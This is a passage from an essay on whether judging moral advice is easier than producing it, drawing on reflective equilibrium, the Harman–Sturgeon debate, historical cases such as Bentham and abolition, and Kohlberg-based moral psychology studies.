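But this doesn't always make judging as hard as producing, because the answer already contains some of the considerations. Suppose a good answer needs three, and each occurs to a given person half the time, independently of the others. That person has a one in eight chance of producing all three (½ × ½ × ½), but a one in two chance of noticing what is missing from an answer that contains two. Now suppose that two of the considerations are obvious to everyone and the third occurs to one person in eight. The chance of producing a complete answer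 is again one in eight, and so is the chance of noticing that an answer omits the third. Judging is then as hard as producing, because the only difficult consideration is the one missing from the answer. The memoir is probably a case of this kind.

A second adviser who asks whether the brother felt free to refuse would change this, as the colleague's question did for the man with the ageing mother. If no adviser raises the question, comparing more replies won't reveal it.

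### Mistakes that the judge shares

A judge who misses an omission would at least recognise it if someone mentioned it. But sometimes the judge makes the same mistake as the adviser and would keep making it after hearing the objection.

Suppose a planter in the American South in 1850 asks whether he may sell a man away from his wife to pay a debt. His pastor, who also owns slaves, replies that he may, provided he finds a buyer with a reputation for kindness. The planter's neighbours would have thought this humane. They could have preferred it to harsher advice for good reasons and still approved of something monstrous, and asking more neighbours would have produced more approval.

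Showing supporters of slavery the facts might not have helped them see that it was wrong either. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman, 2014) discusses an argument by the philosopher Killoren that many of them had the same facts as slavery's opponents and held logically consistent views, yet still found slavery acceptable. Sherman doubts that they were so well informed, because false beliefs about race were widespread and did much to support slavery. To the extent that their mistake rested on those beliefs, evidence could expose it.

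He also describes a way to discount a judge without settling the moral question. McGrath has accepted that abolitionists had good reason to distrust their opponents, whose financial interest in slavery probably skewed their moral judgment. Sherman points out that people can suspect this without an independent moral check, because financial interests distort views about many other things. An outsider with no opinion about slavery could have given the planter's neighbours less weight for this reason alone.

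This helps outsiders much more than it helps the planter, who shares the interest. It also fails when a mistake benefits nobody in particular, or when everyone available to judge has the same interest. McGrath adds that if a wrong is common enough, the fact that ordinary, decent people commit it will seem like evidence that it isn't wrong.

### Parity in every case or only in some

These arguments would show that judging is as hard as producing in every case only if anyone who can recognise a good moral answer could also have produced it. The nurse's suggestion is a counterexample, and so is the advice of the shopkeeper's neighbour, which an onlooker could recognise as good by its results.

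If the arguments are sound, they establish the narrower claim that judging is no easier than producing when the judge lacks the particular understanding the answer depends on. In the kidney case, the judge must understand how much an old wrong should count. In the memoir case, the judge must understand that consent from someone with nowhere else to live may not be free. The planter's neighbours had no proper sense of what they were doing to the man and his wife.

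This narrower claim is still a problem for anyone choosing between pieces of advice, because people can't always tell when they lack the understanding they need. The woman deciding about the kidney knows she is stuck, but the planter's neighbours would have answered without hesitation, unaware of what they didn't understand.

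## The view that it depends on whether the answer can be checked

According to the third view, judging an answer is easier than producing one when the judge has some way to check it, and moral questions differ greatly in the checks they allow. This would explain why judging was easier for the man with the ageing mother than for the woman deciding about the kidney. He could compare his colleague's objection with his daughter's school timetable, but she had nothing similar to help her choose between the retired judge and the minister.

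This view has consequences that the other two don't, though it may sound like a truism because checking is a way of judging. A piece of advice can contain one claim that anyone can check and another that nobody can, so judging it may be partly easy and partly as hard as writing it. And someone who is good at rejecting bad advice may still do no better than chance when choosing between the replies that remain.

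Nobody knows of a decisive check for hard moral cases. People rely on partial checks, which can show that an answer is flawed but not that it is correct.

### Checking advice about a promise

A man promised a dying friend that he would spend the £20,000 she was leaving him on printing her poems. Her will doesn't mention the poems, so he can legally spend the money as he likes. He has since learned that it would pay for operations to restore the sight of 200 people in another country. He asks six people what to do.

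| Advice | What he finds when he checks it |
|---|---|
| Print the poems, because the operations rarely work | Nearly all of them work |
| Pay for the operations, because nobody can owe the dead anything, but print a few copies, because he owes her that much | The two reasons contradict each other |
| Pay for the operations, because they will help 200 people and the poet will never know | This leaves out her son, who spent the winter typing up the poems |
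| Print the poems, because a promise comes first | The adviser says the opposite when he mentions the patients before the promise |
| Print the poems, because she trusted him and can no longer hold him to his word | No fault |
| Pay for the operations and apologise to her son, because the sight of 200 people matters more than a book | No fault |

The man can look up how often the operations work without having an opinion about promises. But he needs a moral judgment to see why the success rate matters, because it is relevant only if the good the money would do is a reason to spend it on the operations. Correcting the error may not change the verdict either, since the adviser may have a better reason for printing the poems.

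Spotting the contradiction in the second reply takes only logic, but logic doesn't settle which half to give up. The same is true when a principle conflicts with a verdict about a case. In *Ethics and observation*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman (1977) considers the principle that one should always choose to have five people alive and one dead rather than the reverse. It seems right for a doctor who can save five accident victims only by neglecting a sixth. But it implies that a doctor should cut up a healthy patient and give his organs to five others. It would be consistent either to reject the killing and revise or reject the principle, or to keep the principle and accept the killing. Most people give up the principle because they are surer that the killing is wrong, which is a moral judgment.

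The third reply leaves out the son. Anyone who knows the family can point this out, and few people would deny that his hopes matter. People are less likely to agree about the dead. Someone who thinks the dead can be wronged may object that the last reply leaves out the friend, while someone who thinks they can't will see nobody missing. So looking for overlooked people works well for the son, but for the friend it raises the man's original question again.

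The fourth adviser gives different verdicts depending on the order in which the man describes the case. The order must have influenced at least one of the two verdicts, though this doesn't show which one is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* cites a study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which order and wording also influenced professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect.

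Everyone agrees that the order is irrelevant, but people disagree more about other features. Many people think it wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that will kill five others, but acceptable to divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one. Peter Singer argues that the first case provokes a stronger reaction because it resembles the violence that humans faced while they were evolving. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago or only in the last two hundred years. Someone who trusts the common reaction can accept both points and reply that the real difference is that pushing the man uses his body to stop the trolley. To apply the check, people must already agree about which features matter. In the case of the poems, they may disagree about whether it matters that the patients are strangers in another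 country.

### Fit with considered judgments

The man could also ask how well the last two replies fit his other moral convictions. The philosopher John Rawls developed this idea into a method called reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

Reflective equilibrium starts from considered judgments, which people make when they are well informed, are not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain or lose. Rawls also sets aside judgments that people make hesitantly. The person then looks for principles that would explain the remaining judgments. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise whichever they find less convincing after considering the arguments. In the wide version, which Rawls favoured, they also compare rival principles and take account of what they believe about psychology,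 economics and other subjects. They reach equilibrium when all of this fits together.

For example, the man may be sure that he shouldn't have lied to his friend on her deathbed, and equally sure that someone who has promised to deliver a parcel should stop to pull a child out of a river. One principle that fits both judgments is that promises bind people except in emergencies they couldn't have foreseen. He then has to decide whether blindness in another country is that kind of emergency. It has been there for decades, and he could have read about it before he promised. If he decides it doesn't qualify, he will print the poems. Another person with the same two convictions might think an emergency is just as urgent after decades.

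The method can rule out a verdict that someone can't reconcile with beliefs they are surer of. But it relies on moral judgments, and the philosopher Richard Brandt objected that believing something firmly is no reason to think it credible. A person could be confident that morality requires killing at random, and the standard version of the method would let them start with that conviction.

Defenders reply that the justification comes from the process rather than the starting point. A view that someone has compared with its rivals and revised in response to objections usually deserves more trust than one they have never examined. This is reasonable, but the process helps less when people feel sure of a mistaken view. The planter's neighbours had no doubts about the sale. If some did feel faintly uneasy, Rawls's rule about hesitant judgments would have excluded the one reaction that might have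 corrected them. Critics of the rule make a similar point about someone with far-right views who feels only a weak pull towards equality.

Different people can also reach different equilibria. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon recommends going back to where they diverged and asking whether either made a worse decision there. If neither did, he is willing to call both views justified. Rawls accepted that even one person might have no unique equilibrium, and described the method as "a kind of psychology" that doesn't presuppose objective moral truths.

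Reflective equilibrium also takes a lot of work. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider every plausible principle and all the arguments for each. Even in a modest version, the man must work out what he thinks about promises, emergencies and strangers, and by then he will have produced his own answer. The method may make his judgment more reliable, but it doesn't make judging an answer easier than producing one.

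He might prefer to find out what other people conclude after they have thought about the case and heard each other's reasons. This can reveal that people held a verdict only because they had never questioned it. But their agreement is good evidence only if reflection tends to improve moral views and the group includes people who would notice what the others miss. In a hard case, by definition, they won't agree on the verdict, though they may still agree on smaller points, such as that the man owes the son an explanation whatever he does with the money.

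### Screening without ranking

The checks rule out all the advice in the table except the last two pieces, which recommend opposite things. Both advisers have their facts right, are consistent, and take the son into account. They disagree about how much a promise to a dead friend matters compared with the eyesight of 200 strangers, and the checks can't rank their advice without assuming an answer to that question.

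Screening still helps. Suppose ten people reply, four of the replies fail a check, and the other six split evenly between the two verdicts. A reply scores 1 if it has the right verdict and passes the checks, and 0 otherwise. A reply picked at random scores 0.3 on average. If the man first discards the four defective ones, the average rises to 0.5. The gain is the same whether he ought to print the poems or pay for the operations, so he can know that screening helps without knowing which verdict is right. If both verdicts are acceptable, the average rises from 0.6 to 1, and he doesn't need to rank the replies.

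The result can be different if only the verdict matters. Suppose all four defective replies recommend printing the poems. Seven of the ten replies then support printing, but only three of the six that pass the checks. If printing is right, screening has reduced the share of right verdicts from 70% to 50%, because several people gave bad reasons for the right verdict. Someone who wants advice they can understand and defend should still discard those replies, but doing so may not help a person who only wants to do the right thing.

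The third view therefore predicts that judges will help most when much of the advice is careless. When advisers are careful, few replies will fail a check, and the judge will have little other basis for judging them.

### Testing moral claims by observation

Scientists can often run an experiment to decide between two hypotheses that have passed every check on paper. Harman argues that moral principles can't be tested against the world in this way. His example of the patient in Room 306 compares a principle with people's feelings about an imaginary case, whereas physicists can run real experiments as well as thought experiments.

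Harman accepts that people make moral observations. Someone who sees children setting fire to a cat doesn't have to work out that this is wrong. He also accepts that the person's moral outlook shapes what they see, but he thinks all observation is shaped by ideas the observer already has. Even to see that the children are burning a cat, a person has to know what children, cats and fire are. Harman thinks moral observations differ from other observations in what explains them.

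A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." Her thought is evidence for her theory because the best explanation of it includes a real proton that left the trail. If her training and expectations explained the thought just as well on their own, it would not be evidence of a proton. By contrast, when someone sees children burning a cat and thinks this is wrong, the burning and the observer's learned condemnation of cruelty seem enough to explain the thought without any moral fact. Harman concludes that the thought is evidence about the observer, but not about right and wrong.

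Harman considers two replies. The first is that the children may burn the cat because it is wrong, so the wrongness helps explain what the observer sees. Harman answers that their belief that it is wrong would explain this, whether or not the belief is true. The second is that ethics may be like mathematics, since nobody can see the number twelve either. But physicists need mathematics to explain their observations, while nobody seems to need moral principles to explain observations.

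The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts do help to explain what people think and do. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* sets out the test on which he relies. If a fact is irrelevant to explaining something, the thing would have happened even without that fact. So would the observer still have thought that the children were acting wrongly if they hadn't been? Two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, so the children would have to have been doing something else. They might have been petting the cat, as Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022) suggests, and then the observer wouldn't have condemned them. The wrongness therefore passes the test. (It would fail for an observer who hates children and thinks they are up to no good whatever they do.)

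Harman might instead have been asking whether the observer would still think the act was wrong if the children burned the cat exactly as before but this was somehow not wrong. The observer would. Sturgeon accepts this, but points out that the same is true of the physicist. If her theory were badly mistaken and such trails had nothing to do with protons, she would still think she had seen one. Cline (2015), in *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin*, takes the objection to be that the contrast between the two cases depends on assuming that the physicist's theory is roughly true and that the observer's moral views are not. Cline also notes that Harman is not a moral sceptic. Harman thinks that moral properties are identical to certain descriptive properties, which can explain things.

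Some critics of Sturgeon argue that non-moral facts, such as the pain the children cause, fully explain the observer's reaction, so calling what the children do wrong adds nothing to the explanation. His defenders answer that, by the same reasoning, facts about brain cells would make it pointless to explain behaviour by what people want or believe. This is a good reply, because few people think wants and beliefs explain nothing.

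But even if Sturgeon is right, his argument doesn't give us a way to test the advice about the poems. The two remaining advisers agree about what the man promised, what his friend hoped for and how many people would regain their sight. If breaking the promise is wrong, Sturgeon can say it would have been permissible only if something else had been different, such as the friend releasing him from it. But the adviser who thinks he may break the promise also knows that she didn't release him. Neither adviser expects to observe anything that the other doesn't. By contrast, two physicists who disagree about whether a trail comes from a proton or an electron can apply a magnetic field, which bends the two kinds of trail in opposite directions.

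So Sturgeon's reply supports some trust in moral judgment where people share a roughly correct outlook, as most do about burning cats. It gives no way to decide whom to trust when people's outlooks differ.

### Hindsight

People can recognize bad predictions in hindsight. In a few years, the man may know how many people read the poems or how many operations succeeded. But he won't learn from this whether he was free to break his promise, any more than the half-brother's recovery would show that his sister had been obliged to give him a kidney.

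Over longer periods, societies change their verdicts, and many people come to see questions that were once divisive or shocking as settled. Historians can then ask whether people at the time recognised the better answer when they heard it.

In about 1785 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay in favour of decriminalising sex between men, which English law punished by hanging. Bentham (1978), in *Offences Against One's Self*, says that he had tormented himself for years trying to find a good enough reason for such severity. Since both partners are willing, he argues, the act causes pain to neither of them and gives nobody else anything to fear. He then examines the reasons that other writers had given:

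- The lawyer William Blackstone classed the act as an offence against security. Bentham asks whose security it threatens, and complains that English lawyers made no distinction between consent and force.
- Montesquieu thought that it made men weak. Bentham replies that it was common among the ancient Greeks and Romans, whom Europeans admired as soldiers, and he mentions the Theban regiment known as the band of lovers.
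- Voltaire thought that it would destroy the human race if everyone did it. Bentham replies that men who do it can also have children, and that population depends mainly on the supply of food. He adds that celibacy really would end the human race if everyone practised it, so anyone who would burn men for this reason should roast monks over a slow fire.

These checks for factual error and contradiction work well, but people who are able to use them may not. Bentham's educated contemporaries already knew most of what the checks required, since most of his evidence came from Greek and Roman authors they had all read. Yet Montesquieu and Voltaire had not drawn his conclusions. Bentham suspected that Voltaire disbelieved the stories about the Theban lovers because he preferred not to believe them.

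The checks also don't establish Bentham's verdict without the further principle that the law should punish only what does harm. A reader who thought the act sinful in itself could have given up all three arguments and still supported the punishment. Bentham calls the acts "abominations", so he shared some of his contemporaries' distaste, or at least their vocabulary, but he didn't accept distaste as a reason to hang anyone.

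We don't know whether Bentham's contemporaries would have recognised this as the better answer, because he never showed it to the public. Schofield (2014), the general editor of Bentham's collected works, writes that Bentham didn't dare to publish his writings on sexual liberty and believed they would ruin his reputation. He died in 1832, and the essay first appeared in full in 1978. His fear was reasonable. The New Republic's *Homophobia in England, 19th-century* recounts how hostility of this kind drove William Beckford, the richest man in England, into exile. But a reader who found Bentham's argument convincing would have had the same reason to keep quiet, so public hostility is weak evidence about what people could recognise in private.

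Early opponents of slavery did put their case to others. In 1688 four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, sent their local meeting a written protest that appealed to the rule that people should treat others as they would like to be treated. The local meeting considered the matter too weighty to decide and passed it to a regional meeting, which passed it to the yearly meeting. The yearly meeting declined to give a judgment. The Quakers of the Philadelphia area did not forbid members to own slaves until 1776.

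The meetings may have failed to recognise a good moral answer. But they didn't reject the argument, and some of their members owned slaves, so they may have seen that the argument was good and been unwilling to act on it. The Virginian politician Patrick Henry admitted to something similar. In 1773, after receiving an antislavery book by the Quaker Anthony Benezet, he wrote that he could not justify owning slaves but found it inconvenient to live without them. A historian who knew only his conduct would have concluded that the book had failed to convince him.

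Whether judging moral answers is easier than producing them also depends on whose judgment counts. In 1777 Prince Hall and other Black residents of Massachusetts petitioned its legislature to free the people enslaved there, arguing that freedom was their natural right. They recognized this before slave owners changed their minds.

Sturgeon uses the history of abolition to support his reply to Harman. In a passage that Pomona College quotes, he asks why widespread opposition to slavery first arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and mainly in Britain, France, and French- and English-speaking North America. He answers that slavery in North America was much worse than earlier slavery in Latin America. If he is right, people were responding to how bad slavery was, which suggests that their moral judgment was at least somewhat reliable. But historians have long disputed the comparison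 with Latin America, and many of the people who saw slavery most closely defended it.

A more general problem with drawing conclusions from such cases is that people choose them because they already know which side later generations took. They rarely collect moral proposals that people rejected for good reason, or bad ones that people welcomed. In 1927, for example, the United States Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation by eight votes to one. Many educated reformers regarded the practice as progress, but those who resisted this new moral idea were right.

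An invented example shows how misleading the selection can be. Of a hundred unpopular moral proposals from Bentham's time, ten are good and ninety are bad, and readers accept four of the good ones and nine of the bad ones. They are four times as likely to accept a good proposal (40%) as a bad one (10%), so they have some ability to tell them apart. A historian who collects good ideas that were ahead of their time will find the six that readers rejected and may conclude that people can't recognise moral progress, while one who collects successful reforms will find the other four and may conclude the opposite.

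To avoid this, a historian would have to list a period's proposals, whether or not they later succeeded, and count both kinds of mistake. Someone would still have to decide which proposals were good, using the moral views of their own time and assuming that these are better than the earlier ones. That assumption is easy to accept about slavery, but present views were shaped heavily by whichever side won, and a mistake that has lasted until now would look like a correct answer.

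### What would make a moral answer correct

Historians who study these cases assume that some moral answers are better than others. Philosophers disagree about what makes an answer better, and this disagreement affects what it would mean for judging an answer to be easier than producing one.

*Realism, Moral* (Sayre-McCord, 2013) describes moral realism as two claims. The first is that when people call cruelty wrong, they are trying to report a fact, not just expressing a taste. The second is that some of these reports are true. Some realists add that moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks or does, but *Moral realism* (Sayre-McCord, 2005) doesn't treat this as part of the basic view.

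If moral facts are independent in this way, judges can be systematically wrong, as the planter's neighbours were. Realists can count this in their favour, because it explains how whole societies could have been mistaken. On this view, every moral answer would have a true score, and the generator–verifier gap would have a definite size, though perhaps nobody could measure it. Realists don't have to be pessimistic about judges. Sturgeon, a realist, thinks that people's moral judgments usually respond to the moral facts. A realist may think that one of the two remaining pieces of advice about the poems is correct, or that the reasons on each side are equally strong.

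On another view, the correct answer is the one that an idealised judge would give, such as someone who knows all the relevant facts and is calm and impartial. David Hume and Adam Smith proposed early versions of this idea. The idealised judge can't be wrong, because their response is what makes an answer correct, but real judges often are wrong because they are biased, tired or badly informed. Checks for factual errors and bias are therefore more important on this view, since correcting these brings a judge closer to the conditions that define the right answer.

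But this doesn't make judging easier than producing, because a real judge and a real adviser both have to work out what the idealised judge would say. The idealised judge is also hard to define. If being informed, calm and impartial is enough, two such judges might disagree about the poems, and then neither piece of advice would be the single correct one. If the judge must also be kind or fair, somebody has to make a moral judgment about what kindness and fairness require before anyone can use the definition.

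Other philosophers think there are no moral facts. Harman describes an extreme version of this view, on which nothing is right or wrong, so even slavery was not unjust. He points out that a view can be hard to believe and still be true. On a more moderate version, moral judgments were never meant to describe facts. They express feelings or tell people what to do, so someone who calls slavery wrong is condemning it, and can keep condemning it without making a mistake.

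If the moderate version is right, there is no independent score for a judge's marks to match, so the original question has to change. One could ask instead whether people find it easier to recognise an answer they would stand by after reflection than to think of one. This may have been true of the man whose friend explained what was wrong with his sister's apology. Psychologists can investigate that question without settling whether moral facts exist. Most of the checks also remain useful. For example, someone who condemned the operations in the belief that they rarely worked would have reason to reconsider on learning that they usually do.

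The moderate view also faces objections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Skepticism* points out that someone who says that eating meat is not morally wrong doesn't seem to be expressing any particular emotion. Moral claims also appear inside longer sentences, such as "If breaking the promise is wrong, he should print the poems", which a person can accept without condemning anything. Defenders of the view have replies, but these are controversial. If they succeed, the man choosing between the last two pieces of advice has to decide what he is committed to, because there is no moral fact for him to discover. An adviser might help him most by asking how he would explain his choice to the son.

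## Whether people recognise better moral reasoning than they can produce

The man who couldn't say what was wrong with his sister's apology recognised the explanation as soon as a friend gave it. Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested whether people can generally recognise better moral reasoning than they can produce. Most have used a theory by the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who sorted moral reasoning into six stages.

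Kohlberg asked people about invented dilemmas. In the best known, a man called Heinz can't afford the only drug that might save his dying wife, and the chemist who invented it refuses to lower the price. Heinz considers stealing it. Kohlberg cared more about the reasons people gave than about whether they thought Heinz should steal the drug. The table illustrates each stage with a reason for stealing it.

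| Stage | A reason for stealing the drug |
|---|---|
| 1 | Heinz will get into trouble if he lets his wife die |
| 2 | He may need her to look after him one day |
| 3 | A good husband would do it |
| 4 | He has a duty to his wife, and society depends on people doing their duty |
| 5 | Laws against theft exist to protect people, and a life matters more than property |
| 6 | Anyone would agree to it who didn't know whether they would be Heinz, his wife or the chemist |

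Psychologists call Stages 5 and 6 postconventional because someone who reasons at these stages judges laws and customs by the ideals they are supposed to serve.

### Preferring reasoning above one's own stage

In 1969 James Rest, Elliot Turiel and Kohlberg published an experiment with schoolchildren. After finding each child's stage of moral reasoning, they showed the child advice about moral dilemmas from one stage below the child's own, one stage above and two stages above. The children rated the advice, to measure preference, and restated it in their own words, to measure comprehension. *Moral justification of acts judged to be morally right* (Nisan and Koriat, 1989) reports that the children thought the higher-stage arguments better and more convincing. But the higher the stage, the more trouble they had restating the advice.

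Rest studied this further in his doctoral research, summarised in *Moral Schemas and Tacit Judgement* (Narvaez and Bock, 2002). People who understood the statements at one stage also understood those at every earlier stage. They could understand some reasoning above the stage they mostly used in their own answers, and they preferred the highest stage they could understand. Rest concluded that a new stage appears first in what people prefer, then in what they understand, and last in what they say unprompted.

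If he was right, people can recognise somewhat better reasoning than they usually produce. Someone who says that a good husband would steal the drug might find the argument from duty more convincing when they hear it. But Rest also found that people who understood a higher stage produced some reasoning at that stage. So the best reasoning people can produce is closer than their usual reasoning to the best they can recognise.

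Higher-stage statements also tend to use harder language, so people might have been responding to the vocabulary. Walker, de Vries and Bichard allowed for this in a 1984 experiment and still found that people preferred the higher stages. *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task* (Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden, 2001) reports that the earlier experiments generally found that people could accurately paraphrase reasoning only up to one stage above their own. So when people prefer an argument two stages above their own, it is unclear what they like about it.

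### Sorting reasons from simplistic to wise

Boom and colleagues tested whether people who didn't know Kohlberg's theory would put its stages in his order. They took nine statements about a dilemma from Kohlberg's scoring manual, covering Stages 1 to 5 and the steps in between, and adapted them to roughly equal length. Participants sorted the statements from "simplistic" to "wise", whether or not they agreed with the action each one supported. They did this for three sets of statements.

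| Group | Number of people | Average correlation with Kohlberg's order | Stage up to which the ordering was clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch university students, 1998 | 275 | 0.59 | 4 |
| Dutch university students, 1999 | 278 | 0.53 | 4 |
| Russian pupils aged about 16 | 93 | 0.42 | 3 |
| Russian pupils aged about 14 | 103 | 0.34 | 3 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone sorted the statements exactly as Kohlberg did, and 0 would mean that their order was unrelated to his. Very roughly, a correlation of 0.59 means that people put seven out of ten pairs of statements in Kohlberg's order, and 0.34 means six out of ten. They would get five out of ten by guessing.

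The students agreed that the crudest reasons were the worst, but as a group they didn't distinguish Stage 4 from Stage 5. The pupils' rankings followed the order of the stages only up to Stage 3. Boom and colleagues had predicted this because they think people move to a new stage by seeing what is wrong with their old way of thinking, so they can criticise the stages they have left but not the ones they haven't reached. These results support the view that judging moral reasoning takes the same understanding as producing it.

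It is also compatible with the earlier experiments. A fourteen-year-old can prefer Stage 4 and Stage 5 reasoning to Stage 2 without being able to tell that Stage 5 is more advanced than Stage 4. People may be able to reject crude moral reasoning without being able to rank the rest.

The study is a limited test of recognition against production because it measured people's own stage with a multiple-choice questionnaire, which is itself a recognition task. Another limit is that only two of the 749 participants gave the same ranking for all three sets, although no other overall order fitted the results better than Kohlberg's.

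Some researchers have not found this order of stages. A 1970s study found it in people's ratings of moral statements, but its oldest group consisted of 25 seminary students and 15 doctoral students of moral philosophy. Hofmann, Miller and Epstein (1984), in *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, repeated the analysis with 234 people, the oldest of whom were mostly graduate students in education, and found no clear order. One of the two versions of Stage 5 came out below Stage 2, and the adults scored about the same as pupils aged 13 to 16.

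Hofmann and colleagues blamed the questionnaire rather than Kohlberg's theory. Alternatively, the order of the stages may be clearest to people who have learned to argue this way, such as moral philosophers. They are also the people most able to produce Stage 5 reasoning.

### Two tests with different results

The questionnaire they used was the Defining Issues Test, which Rest developed in the 1970s. It is a recognition task. People read six dilemmas, each followed by twelve statements, rate how much each statement matters and rank the four most important. Narvaez and Gleason (2007), in *The Relation of Moral Judgment Development and Educational Experience to Recall*, give examples from the Heinz dilemma:

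- A Stage 3 statement asks whether it is natural for a loving husband to care enough to steal.
- A Stage 4 statement reads "Whether a community's laws are going to be upheld".
- A Stage 5 statement asks what values will govern how people treat one another.

The most widely used score, the P score, depends on how highly people rank the postconventional statements. Its maximum is 95.

Kohlberg preferred a production task, the Moral Judgment Interview. An interviewer asks whether Heinz should steal the drug and why, and follows up with questions such as whether he should do it if he doesn't love his wife. Scorers compare the person's reasons with examples in the manual. Kohlberg teased researchers who used Rest's test by comparing it to alchemy, because he doubted that a few ratings could yield such valuable information.

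Narvaez and Bock write that the Defining Issues Test finds widespread postconventional reasoning, while the interview finds little at Stage 5 and almost none at Stage 6. *Does It Matter How One Assesses Moral Reasoning?*, an article in *Business & Society*, found that people scored significantly higher when they had to recognise moral reasoning than when they had to formulate it. The article calls the recognition scores inflated and warns that most research on the moral reasoning of managers and business students relies on them.

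Stevens (1977), in *Moral Recognition Versus Spontaneous Production of Moral Reasoning*, gave people aged 15 to 72 a test of recognising moral reasoning and a test of producing it. Scores on the two tests were related in similar ways to age, education and social class, but Stevens concluded that the tests measure different things and that researchers shouldn't substitute one for the other.

It is hard to say how much better people are at recognising moral reasoning than at producing it, partly because guessing can raise a recognition score. Suppose three of the twelve statements about Heinz are postconventional. Someone who ranks the statements at random will give those three a quarter of the available points on average. In an interview, someone who can't produce postconventional reasoning gets no credit for it.

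The interview and the Defining Issues Test are also scored differently. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) explain in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* that the interview's scorers follow four steps to separate the structure of a person's reasoning from its content, which the Defining Issues Test doesn't do. A person could therefore score higher on the test because it counts more things as postconventional, even if they could have produced all the reasoning they recognise.

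### Understanding that people can't put into words

Narvaez and Bock think the interview misses much of what people understand. They compare the person who fails it to a world-class athlete who coaches a youth team badly because they can't turn their skill into instructions. Similarly, a woman may sense that a law is unfair to people who had no say in it, but only recognise this as her reason when she reads it.

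Rest and colleagues use the simpler example of your telephone number from ten years ago, which is easier to pick out of a list of five than to recall. This shows that recognition can be easier than production, but it fits moral reasoning poorly because you once knew the whole number, and the list only helps you retrieve it. A person who ranks a Stage 5 statement highly may never have thought of the argument before, and may not understand it when ranking it.

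There is better evidence that high scorers understand the arguments. Narvaez and Gleason asked 87 undergraduates, seminary students and graduate students to read and then recall stories and newspaper articles that contained moral arguments. People with higher scores on the Defining Issues Test remembered more of the most advanced arguments, even after the researchers controlled for age and education. In an earlier study by Narvaez, high scorers also recalled advanced arguments that were not in the story.

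These people had to put the arguments in their own words, so they were not just choosing impressive statements. But making up a new argument is also producing one. The results suggest that the interview underestimates what some people can say. If so, the gap between recognising and producing is smaller than the two tests imply.

### Wording, verbal ability and politics

People might also choose postconventional statements because they sound profound. Rest tried to detect this by adding statements that sound lofty but mean nothing, such as "Whether the essence of living is more encompassing than the termination of dying". Researchers discard a questionnaire if the person ranks too many of these highly.

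This precaution is sensible, but it only catches people who choose nonsense. Someone may reject the line about the essence of living and still prefer a grand statement to an equally good plain one. The real statements are also deliberately incomplete, so that readers have to supply the rest of the argument. A person who ranks the statement about values highly may be thinking of equal rights or of the Ten Commandments, and gets the same score either way.

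A more serious problem is that scores on the Defining Issues Test may reflect verbal ability. In *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct From Verbal Ability?*, Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995) found that two groups of highly gifted adolescents scored higher on the test than college freshmen four or five years older. The adolescents' verbal ability appeared to explain this, and the researchers could not confirm that the test measured anything distinct from it.

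Verbal ability might help people understand moral arguments, so choices that depend on it can still have some value. But a gifted fourteen-year-old has had little experience of marriage, debt or illness. If she scores higher than an older student mainly because she reads well, her score is weak evidence of whether she would recognise good advice on those subjects.

Politics may affect the scores as well. In 1983 Nicholas Emler, Stanley Renwick and Bernadette Malone asked students to complete the Defining Issues Test as themselves, then again as a radical or a conservative would. Moderate and right-wing students scored higher when they answered as a radical. Emler and his colleagues concluded that differences between adults on the test mostly reflect political ideology, not how far their moral reasoning has developed.

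The right-wing students in the experiment must have recognised postconventional reasoning in some sense, since they could pick it out when playing a radical, but they didn't rank it first when answering for themselves. Narvaez and Bock describe something similar among fundamentalist seminary students, who seemed to understand postconventional statements but preferred ones that fitted their religious beliefs. The test underestimates what both groups can recognise. It may also overestimate what a left-wing student can recognise, if the student chooses postconventional statements because they sound left-wing.

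Rest and colleagues accept that scores correlate with political attitudes, typically between 0.40 and 0.65, but reply that height and weight are also correlated without being the same thing. They cite a review of more than twenty studies in which scores still predicted other outcomes after allowing for political attitudes and verbal ability. This is good evidence that the test measures something besides political attitudes and verbal ability, but it doesn't show how much of the difference between the two tests comes from moral understanding.

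### Whether a higher stage means a better answer

All of these studies use Kohlberg's stages to measure the quality of moral reasoning, so the stages serve as the true score u in the generator–verifier gap. If the stages are wrong about what makes reasoning good, a person who ranks statements in Kohlberg's order has shown only that they agree with Kohlberg.

Kohlberg argued that the later stages of moral reasoning are also better, and he based Stage 6 on John Rawls's theory of justice. Many critics in philosophy objected that this took sides in a dispute that philosophers hadn't settled. Rest and colleagues still think that higher is better, but they define postconventional reasoning more loosely. It must appeal to ideals that people can share, apply them fairly to everyone, and leave them open to criticism.

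On this definition, nearly all modern moral philosophers reason postconventionally, including Rawls and the libertarian Robert Nozick. Rawls thought justice requires society to arrange inequalities so that they benefit the worst off. Nozick thought that taxing people for this purpose violates their rights. A reader who recognises both as postconventional still doesn't know which of them is right. Nor does recognising the stage of an answer to the Heinz dilemma show whether Heinz should steal the drug, since Kohlberg's manual contains reasons for both choices at every stage.

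So even if people reliably recognise higher-stage reasoning, they may be bad at recognising the right verdict. Like the checks on the advice about the poems, the stages can at best rule out poor replies, such as one that considers only whether Heinz might get caught.

The definition also excludes some serious moral views. Someone who thinks that whatever God commands is right, and that humans should not question it, doesn't count as postconventional. Many people would agree that reasons should be open to criticism, but this requirement is itself a moral position. A devout person who scores low on the test may have understood every statement and rejected the assumption behind the scoring.

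The kind of question the test asks is another difficulty. Rest and colleagues distinguish macromorality, which concerns laws, institutions and relations between strangers, from micromorality, which concerns how people treat those they deal with in person. They think Kohlberg's approach works best for macromorality. They place concern for people to whom someone is personally attached in the least advanced of three ways of thinking.

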